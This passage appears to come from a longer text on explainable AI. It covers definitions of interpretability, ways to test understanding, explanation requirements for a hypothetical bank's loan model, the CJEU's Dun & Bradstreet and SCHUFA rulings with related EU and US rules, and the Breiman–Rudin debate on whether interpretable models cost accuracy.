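A requirement should also state whether people need the explanation before, during or after the event. In the paper's example, Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself. The explanation is true and clear, but it comes too late to help him get a coffee.

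### What counts as understanding

The template does not define "understand". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives three things people may mean when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's four-row table easily meets this standard. Lipton stresses that size matters more than type, so a huge linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size can refer to the whole model or to the part used for one decision. A tree that asks up to ten yes-or-no questions in a row can contain 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers at most ten. A loan officer could trace one refusal in a minute, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everybody would have to read all of it.

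Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton warns that these weights can be fragile, so reading one as the strength of a feature's link to the outcome can mislead, even though each part of the model is easy to describe. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccination could look harmful only because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

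Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution. Neural networks have no such guarantee, as Breiman showed by training one network repeatedly. Such a guarantee matters to a developer who retrains the model every month, but not to an applicant.

Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Anyone can add feature 4 to twice feature 17 by hand, but if the bank does not disclose what those features are, no part of the formula has an intuitive meaning. A team that needs both properties should therefore ask for both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey from which the 2026 paper adapts its four terms, instead treats Lipton's notions as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

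Lipton's notions describe models, whereas Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), covers how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. They expect a selective answer that gives one or two of the many causes. Explaining is also social, because the explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes. A loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her when it approved her sister. The answers could be quite different, and the full list of model weights would give her neither directly.

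In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) add that a successful explanation must take account of how the listener's understanding progresses. Unlike a printed letter, a member of staff on the telephone can do this.

In 2021, the US standards agency, NIST, combined several such demands into four principles. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs. The reasons should be meaningful to the people who receive them. They should also accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only within its knowledge limits, meaning under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. For example, a model trained on salaried employees should not score a farmer without a warning.

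The second and third of these demands, meaning and accuracy, often conflict. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, attributes the conflict to two different mental processes. He defines an explanation as a detailed account of the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation as what the output means for the person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

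Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the details of what they see and a simple gist, and prefer to base decisions on the least precise version that still makes the distinction they need. He concludes that an interpretable system should give no more detail than a decision requires. A prospective tenant, for example, needs to know that she was rejected because she has no rental history. The coefficients of the equation used to reject her would be useful mainly to an analyst.

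This is good advice for letters to applicants, but a gist can include a judgement that the reader might not share. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a system estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial, and advises against antibiotics. The suggested interpretation is that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping. Some doctors would not treat a 10 per cent chance as negligible, and Broniatowski himself notes that an expert might prescribe the drug as a precaution. The estimate should therefore be available to anyone who wants it.

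Some readers may need a complete account, while others need a usable one. When a team shortens an account, it can check whether readers of the short version still reach the right answers on the aspect named in the requirement. If they do, whatever the team left out does not matter for that requirement.

### Ways to set a pass mark

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers often judged interpretability on the principle that you know it when you see it, and proposed three levels of evaluation.

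Application-grounded evaluation is the most demanding kind. Real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether an explanation improves the work, for instance by helping people find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare the result with what people achieve using human-written explanations. This comparison is valuable because some matters are hard to explain by any means.

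Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people, who are cheaper to recruit than experts. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. A third task asks people to choose the better of two explanations, which is easy to run but measures only their preferences. Bohlender and Köhl insist that feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it, so this task should not be used to decide whether a requirement has been met.

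Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model, without involving human subjects. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Such measures are easy enough to run after every change to the software. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works. A depth limit that suits data scientists may allow trees that are far too deep for applicants to follow.

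Even simulatability has no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted correct answers, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. These measures could rank the same models differently, so a requirement has to specify the task as well as the score.

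### Four requirements for the loan model

Suppose the bank has replaced its four-row table with a model that uses 30 features. Its requirements might look like this.

| Who, and in what context | What they must understand | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant, reading the letter at home without help | What would have changed the decision | 50 people each judge five altered versions of an application. At least 80 per cent of them get four or more right within ten minutes. |
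| Loan officer, with the applicant waiting | Whether the estimate rests on wrong or missing information | 20 officers each check 40 applications, ten of them with planted errors, at two minutes each. On average they find eight of the ten and query no more than three of the 30 sound ones. |
| Auditor, with full access and one week | Whether the model penalizes where people live | The auditor receives six versions of the model, some with a planted penalty for certain postcodes, and classifies all six correctly. |
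| Developer, with a fault report and one working day | What causes the fault | The developer finds a planted fault and, before repairing it, predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applications. At least 18 predictions are right. |

The applicant's test is a form of simulation. Her letter might state that the bank would have approved the loan if her debts had been below €8,000 or her credit history had been at least six years long. The altered versions would include one with debts of €7,000 and one with €10,000, and the testers would run the model to get the correct answers. Someone who guessed would get four or more of the five right about 19 per cent of the time, so a score of 80 per cent is well beyond luck. The bank should also test a refusal that gives no reasons, in case readers can work out the answers from common sense.

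The officer's pass mark has two halves because an officer could find all the errors by querying every application. The auditor does not know how many of the six models have the penalty, and if she guessed by tossing a coin for each, she would have a 1 in 64 chance of classifying them all correctly. Her test covers a fairly crude kind of discrimination, so passing it would not show that she could detect a subtler kind.

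Bohlender and Köhl suggest measuring an engineer's understanding by whether she can fix a bug, but point out that someone could hand her the fix. The developer therefore has to predict which applications the fault will affect. If she can, she probably knows what the fault is.

Other banks could reasonably choose different numbers from those in the table, and higher stakes justify a higher mark. To help set the mark, a bank can have an experienced loan officer write some letters by hand and test how well readers understand them. If readers of these letters also score below 80 per cent, better wording alone is unlikely to be enough, and the bank may need to simplify the model or offer help by telephone.

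### What happened in real projects

Few projects seem to work this way. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, and seven named the lack of standard approaches. Data scientists could use established tools to explain models to technical colleagues but had no standard method for end users. One said a team needs to know its users' background and how much explanation they are willing to take. The interviewees also struggled with requests for explanation that arrived after a system was in use.

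The obvious remedy is to ask users early on what they want explained, but how they are asked matters. Earlier research had found that people tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, therefore asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them in the last three programs they had used. They identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers. Some concerned how an algorithm worked, while others concerned how to carry out an operation or why a program had behaved unexpectedly.

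Experts may be unable to say what explanations they need until they have a system in front of them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old, and one described the judgement as a gut feeling. When the team asked clinicians what explanations they would need, the clinicians could not say.

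The developers gave the clinicians only the model's estimate and waited for questions. For the first infant, the estimate matched the clinicians' view that the risk was low, and nobody was curious. For the second, the estimate was 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried. Hanne, a specialist, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another child by replaying the same ten seconds until they all saw the signs. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the model's estimate for each five-second stretch of video.

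With the third infant, the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part of the video and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little without other signs. The eighth infant was the real test. The model estimated the risk at 76 per cent, while the clinicians considered it low. Hanne first asked herself what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to monitor the child more closely.

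The team had expected to need technical methods for explaining the model's inner workings. In Köhl's template, it had identified the right target group but the wrong aspect. The clinicians wanted to know which parts of the video to look at again so they could judge for themselves. Sporsem and colleagues call such demands evaluative requirements, because meeting them lets users compare a system's output with their own assessment.

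The study gives strong support for watching people work with a prototype before deciding what goes in the template's blanks. It does not show that the graph improved diagnosis, because it covers only nine infants and three clinicians, who saw each estimate only after deciding on treatment. Two authors were also informants, and the hospital and university may profit if the system reaches the market.

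The clinicians may also not have understood the model. The graph showed when the estimate rose but not why. They saw a fist, but the model may have reacted to something else in the same few seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians assume that the system reasons as they do and give it too much weight. Forward simulation could test for this. If clinicians know what the model responds to, they should be able to watch a new video and predict where the graph will rise.

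### Conflicts with efficiency, privacy and security

Habiba and colleagues asked 14 interviewees what explainability had to be traded against. Nine mentioned security and privacy, seven accuracy, and six performance and resources. These answers are opinions based on experience, and nobody measured the losses, but they suggest that a team that considers only accuracy will overlook the trade-off these interviewees mentioned most often.

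The loss of efficiency is the easiest to estimate. The bank runs its model once to score an application. To find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, it might try changing each of the 30 features, then every pair, then every set of three. If each feature has only two values, that makes 4,525 runs. At a hundredth of a second each, they would take about 45 seconds, too long for an officer with a customer waiting but acceptable for a letter sent the next day. Explanations also take up people's time. The Norwegian clinicians had to replay videos and think about disagreements, and Sporsem and colleagues advise telling managers early that such a system will slow the work down.

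Explanations can help or harm privacy. Droste and colleagues give the example of a telephone app that asks for access to a user's contacts, where an explanation helps her protect her privacy. But if a letter lists an applicant's debts, anyone else in her household who opens it will see them. The bank could state the main reason in the letter and keep the figures behind a login, but this would make them harder to find for people who rarely go online.

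The conflict with security is harder to resolve. One of Habiba's interviewees described a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explains in detail why it flagged a claim, fraudsters learn what to avoid next time. Honest customers still need some explanation, because the system will sometimes flag them by mistake.

People can also exploit an explanation without breaking any rules. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve the debt ratio in their credit score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, which makes them no more able to repay. Paying off a debt also improves the ratio, but it makes them safer borrowers too. A bank can therefore avoid part of the conflict by using features that are hard to improve without becoming more likely to repay. Fraud detection has fewer such features because fraudsters try to look like honest customers.

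Naming a target group in each requirement helps here, because the bank does not have to tell everyone the same thing. An auditor bound to secrecy can see the whole fraud model, while customers see much less. Someone still has to decide how much less and record the decision. Chazette and colleagues recommend catalogues of how explainability helps or harms other qualities, so that teams can spot conflicts while they are still analysing requirements. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that a requirements engineer mediate. The engineer would identify the people concerned, document what each group needs and why, agree on a common vocabulary, negotiate the conflicts, and settle how much explanation is enough for each group. The researchers had not yet tried the procedure on a project.

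A record of one such decision could be short. Suppose the bank's fraud check holds up an application because the employer's telephone number appears on a dozen others. The bank could tell the applicant about the number, tell her nothing, or tell her that it could not confirm her employment and ask for a payslip. It chooses the third option because an honest applicant can respond to it and a fraudster learns little from it. The record should list the two rejected options and name the person who approved the choice. It should also include the drawback that an honest applicant cannot dispute the rule about telephone numbers, and identify who can examine that rule on her behalf. It should specify what would lead the bank to reconsider, such as finding that more than one in 20 applicants held up by the rule were honest.

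## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A bank can choose how well its staff should understand its model, but it has less freedom in what it tells the people it refuses. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Only the regulation's preamble explicitly mentions a right to an explanation, and a preamble is not binding by itself, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

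### A contract for ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused the claimant, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting", but the Austrian court did not consider this enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

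CK had a final judgment but still no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done its duty, even though the company had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court noticed that the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, although she had been refused because she was assessed as unreliable for a payment of €10 a month.

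The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

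### Why the algorithm is not an explanation

The CJEU began with the wording, which differs between the EU's official languages. The Dutch text requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can usually express her point of view and contest the result, but she can do neither properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for her. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise, transparent,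 intelligible and easily accessible form.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The company must give an explanation even when the calculation is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court does not use the term.

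The ruling gives CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. A separate part of Article 15 lets her see the personal data held about her, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes in it corrected. The company must also explain why its "equal weighting" account pointed to good credit when the actual assessment did not. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and without the formula or other people's scores she cannot rerun the calculation. Testing whether the explanation is faithful falls mainly to courts and data protection authorities, which can demand information that she cannot.

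### What happens to trade secrets

Austrian law used to generally deny people access if it would compromise a company's business secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out. Trade secrets deserve protection, but someone has to weigh them against the person's rights in each case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Protecting a secret also cannot justify withholding all information.

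A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment leaves open whether the company must hand over the information as soon as it withholds something or only once the applicant complains. If a complaint is needed, an applicant who does not know she can complain will get only what the company chooses to give her.

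The conflict should rarely arise at the hypothetical bank, because the bank can tell an applicant that their debts were too high, and by how much, without revealing its formula.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies could argue that it didn't apply to them because they only calculate scores and lenders make the decisions. SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ.

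The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without this rule, OQ could have been left with no explanation. The agency would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

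Calling the score a decision also brings it under the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions of this kind. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption covered credit scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

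The rule sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". If a bank refuses everyone whose estimated probability of repayment is below 0.60, it clearly draws strongly on the estimate, even if an employee signs each letter. If its loan officers review each file independently and approve a third of the applicants below 0.60, it probably does not. A bank whose officers overrule the model once in fifty cases would be unwise to assume that the rule doesn't apply to it.

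### Three European rights in December 2026

Two newer laws add rights. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not ordinary mortgages. The AI Act covers uses that its drafters listed as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment.

| Right | What triggers it | Who must explain | What they must explain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
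| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Whoever controls the data processing | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national law |
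| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | The role of the system in the decision and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies from 2 August 2026, but probably of no use yet |

For a refused borrower, the directive is now the easiest of the three to use. She only has to show that automated processing played a part in assessing her, not that the decision was solely automated. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask for a person to review the decision. But a directive binds governments, which must pass laws to put it into effect. If her country is late in passing one, she generally cannot enforce the directive against a private bank and has to rely on the GDPR.

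The GDPR may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as forbidden unless an exception applies. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations were still to come when White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on it the next day. For now, companies must follow the existing text as the CJEU has interpreted it.

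The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and still took effect on the original date. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed.

An applicant could reply that the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* refers to systems on the list, and that the list is already part of the Act. She would probably still lose, because the amended Act applies to most high-risk systems in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Scoring models in use in December 2026 predate the cutoff, so some could stay outside the Act for years, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

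The delay matters most to job applicants. Suppose an employer's software ranks 300 candidates, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and chooses one person to hire. The software alone eliminated the other 260, who can ask for an explanation under the GDPR if losing the job is a significant enough effect. If the recruiter did not draw strongly on the ranking, the 39 she turned down have no such right, and the credit directive does not cover hiring. Article 86 would let them ask what part the ranking played and what the main elements of the decision were.

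Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's standard for the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, since both laws refer to meaningful explanations or information. That seems likely. BEUC also wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as poor validation or a lack of human oversight. There is less support for this in Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

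### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. It cannot simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score, and the regulation has no exception for complex models.

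The duty is broad but requires little detail. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But it must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if she cannot see the connection with creditworthiness.

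The commentary gives lenders more than one way to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for debt and 10 for credit history. People who only just passed average 25 and 20, so she falls furthest below them on debt. All applicants average 30 and 35, so she falls furthest below them on credit history. With 30 features and room for four reasons, two lenders could use the same model, send the same person different lists, and both comply with the rule.

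A European explanation has to go further, since a list of factors does not describe the procedure that a company applied. But the American system reaches more people, because a rejected credit applicant is told the reasons, or that she has a right to them, without having to know the law. Europeans have to request the information themselves under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. American job applicants are entitled to less than credit applicants. Before rejecting someone because of an outside agency's background report, an employer must give her a copy of the report, but federal law does not generally require it to explain its decision.

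Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on the risks that models, including AI models, pose to banks and insurers. From 1 May 2027, institutions will have to keep track of their models, rate the risk of each, and document, review and monitor them accordingly. Under such rules, a bank needs to understand a model so that it can control it, but the guideline gives a refused borrower no right to an explanation. It could still help her indirectly, because a bank that has documented why its model uses a feature will find it easier to answer when she asks.

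### Explanations that are lawful and useless

In 2026, Górski argued that an explanation can satisfy the law and still be useless, as did Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber in a separate work. Suppose the hypothetical bank's only explanation in its letter to the refused applicant is that it would have approved her if she had earned €400,000 a year. This is true, short and easy to understand, and it describes how a change in her data would have led to a different result, but she can do nothing with it. A letter listing all 30 features, with a sentence about statistical methods, would be just as accurate and no more helpful.

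The best reply is that neither letter is lawful. The CJEU said that a national court could accept a counterfactual, but not that any true counterfactual would be enough. Its main test is whether the information lets the person contest the decision effectively, so on this reading a useless explanation fails. The €400,000 letter leaves out that her debts and short credit history led to the refusal, so she cannot dispute either.

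The critics' worry is reasonable even if this reply gets the law right, because the reply depends on somebody enforcing it. An applicant may not realise that the bank's letter is useless, since she has never seen what the bank left out. If she does complain, she may wait a long time. CK won her case in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to have the judgment enforced when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

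BEUC fears that Article 86 will become "a purely formal obligation" and proposes guidelines to prevent this. Organisations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and if they refused to explain one, they would have to give reasons within a short deadline. People who found signs of a breach in an explanation could take it to a regulator. These measures would expose more poor explanations, but they would not show whether people understand the explanations they receive. Neither the Court nor BEUC asks companies to test this.

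### A notice for the refused applicant

Suppose the hypothetical bank is in an EU country that has put the credit directive into law. It uses its 30-feature model to refuse credit to a woman with debts of €11,000 and a three-year credit history. Its notice might read as follows.

> We have refused your application for a loan of €6,000. A computer program estimated how likely you are to repay. We approve a loan if the estimate is 60 per cent or more, and yours was 50 per cent. No member of staff took part in this decision. The main reasons were your debts (€11,000) and the length of your credit history (three years). Among our past customers, people with large debts and short histories repaid less often, and the program lowers its estimate most when someone has both. We would have approved this application if your debts had been below €8,000, or if your credit history had been at least six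 years long, with everything else the same. We may change our rules, so this is not a promise about future applications. The enclosed sheet lists all the information about you that the program used, and where we got it. Please check it. The program can also be wrong about people in unusual circumstances, for example if your income varies a lot during the year. If you disagree, please call us on the number below. You can correct mistakes, tell us anything relevant that the program did not use, and ask how other changes would have affected the result. An employee with the power to approve your loan will then review your application. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

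The notice appears to meet most of the Court's test. The enclosed sheet shows the applicant which of her data the bank used. The second paragraph sets out the procedure, and the third gives the principle behind her low estimate. The fourth explains how a change in her data would have led to a different result. This gives her something specific to contest, such as a debt she has already paid off. The notice includes the sentence about unusual circumstances because the credit directive also requires the lender to explain the risks of automated processing.

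The applicant cannot check whether the notice describes what the bank "actually applied". If the model had relied heavily on her postcode, the two counterfactuals could still be true while the stated main reasons were false. The bank should therefore have someone compare a sample of notices with the model and keep the results for the data protection authority. It should also test the notice with the reader test it set for refused applicants, because the Court requires an intelligible explanation.

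If one of the 30 features is a score from a credit agency, as is common, the enclosed sheet might show "agency score: 412", which means nothing to the applicant. The bank may not know how the agency calculated it. If the bank draws strongly on that score, the SCHUFA ruling entitles her to an explanation from the agency too, so the notice should name the agency and tell her she can ask it for one.

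## Choosing a model: what interpretability costs in performance

If the bank used a model that its staff could read, they could check each refusal notice against the model and would not need a separate method to work out why it refused someone. The bank would hesitate only if a readable model predicted repayment less well. Researchers have argued since at least 2001 about how often that happens.

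### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his preferred alternative, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. To build a random forest, a computer grows perhaps 100 trees on the same data, with some randomness in how it grows each. Every tree classifies a new case, and the answer with the most votes wins. The trees' mistakes are partly accidental, so the vote cancels many of them out, but nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

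His evidence included a comparison on ten data sets. These are five of them, with the percentage of test cases each method got wrong.

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman advised people to find an accurate model first and try to understand it afterwards.

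In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and debt. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once it is properly prepared. She points out that DARPA illustrated its explainable AI programme with a chart, not based on any data, in which accuracy fell smoothly as explainability rose.

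In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman blamed decision trees for the faults of CART, the 1984 program he used to grow them. CART picks the best first question, then the best next one, and never checks whether a worse first question would have led to a better tree. Newer programs search for the best whole tree and often finish within minutes. Linear regression, Breiman's other example of a simple model, has a different limitation. If it uses age, its score must change by the same amount with every year, but the risk that an offender will reoffend falls with age and then levels off.

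Rudin also separates noisy problems from problems without noise. A photograph shows whether it contains a chair, so a good enough model can be right almost every time. But two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one later falls ill, which no model can predict from the records. Breiman's figures roughly fit this distinction. The forest's advantage is large for letters and digits, which have right answers, and small for diabetes, which depends on many unmeasured factors. The glass data fit less well, since both methods often fail and the forest is still eight points better.

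Some of the best early evidence came from credit scoring, which is a noisy problem. In a 2001 reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. He tried to improve his readable scorecard by making it more complex and gained nothing. The scorecard still slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman dismissed the result as an exception.

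Readable models can end up more accurate, because people can use them to find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The team made significant gains by reading its models, correcting the records (some dated from the 1890s), and refitting the models.

A complex model also gives people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. She sees no obvious way for a company to make money from three rules that anyone can copy, which may be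 one reason people still use black boxes where these models have no advantage.

### Why a simple model probably exists

Rudin and her colleagues have tried to explain mathematically why simple models do so well on noisy problems. They start from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many good models of the same data. (Huang and Grote use the name Rashomon for a different problem, that of many true counterfactuals.) With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression. Breiman observed that many of these regressions usually have errors within 1 per cent of the smallest, even though they use different variables.

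Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a definition. Choose a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average penalty of model f on the training data, let f* be the model in the class with the lowest average penalty, and let θ be a small margin. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class for which

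L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

If the best model's average penalty is 0.200 and the margin is 0.002, a model with a penalty of 0.2015 belongs to the set and one with 0.203 does not. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

To see why a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, suppose the class consists of wavy curves, each with a smoother curve close to it. Curves that lie close together make similar predictions, so their penalties are similar. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a wavy curve and everything in its neighbourhood, it also contains the nearby smooth curve. The more of these neighbourhoods fit inside the set, the more smooth curves it contains.

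Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that are nearly as good as the best. When outcomes are partly random, a complex model is more likely to fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts notice this in their tests and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share is nearly as good as the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed this share, called the Rashomon ratio, on 19 data sets and found that it fell as the trees and linear models grew more complex.

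The inference fails if the simpler class cannot approximate the complex one. Millions of neural networks may recognize chairs equally well, but if no short decision tree comes close to any of them, every model in the set will be unreadable. The inference is also weaker for problems with little noise, where a simple model's small errors can put it outside the margin. Even when a simple model exists, Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model can be computationally very hard. "Simple" here means belonging to a simpler mathematical class, which does not guarantee that a loan officer could understand the model.

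Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching for a readable model, because this takes little effort and helps show whether the search is worth starting. If the methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and may contain a readable model.

The existence of many good models is also a reason to interpret any one of them cautiously. D'Amour (2021) stresses in *Revisiting Rashomon* that equally accurate models can process the same data in substantially different ways. Suppose the bank has two equally accurate, readable models, one relying on debt and the other on how long people have lived at their address. Each would show accurately why it refused an applicant, but neither would show what causes people to default. The two models might also refuse different people, and the bank could not use accuracy to justify choosing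 one over the other.

### An additive model of the loan table

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, x₁ to xₙ are the features, and each f is the curve fitted to its feature. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The contribution of income does not depend on any other feature, so a loan officer can read from a single chart how much a given income adds to the score. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually convert the sum into a probability, but a plain sum is enough for the bank's four-row table.

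Suppose each row of the table describes the same number of applicants. Their average probability of repayment is 0.6875. Low debt adds 0.0875 to this and high debt subtracts the same amount. A long credit history adds 0.0625 and a short one subtracts 0.0625.

| Debt | Credit history | Original estimate | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
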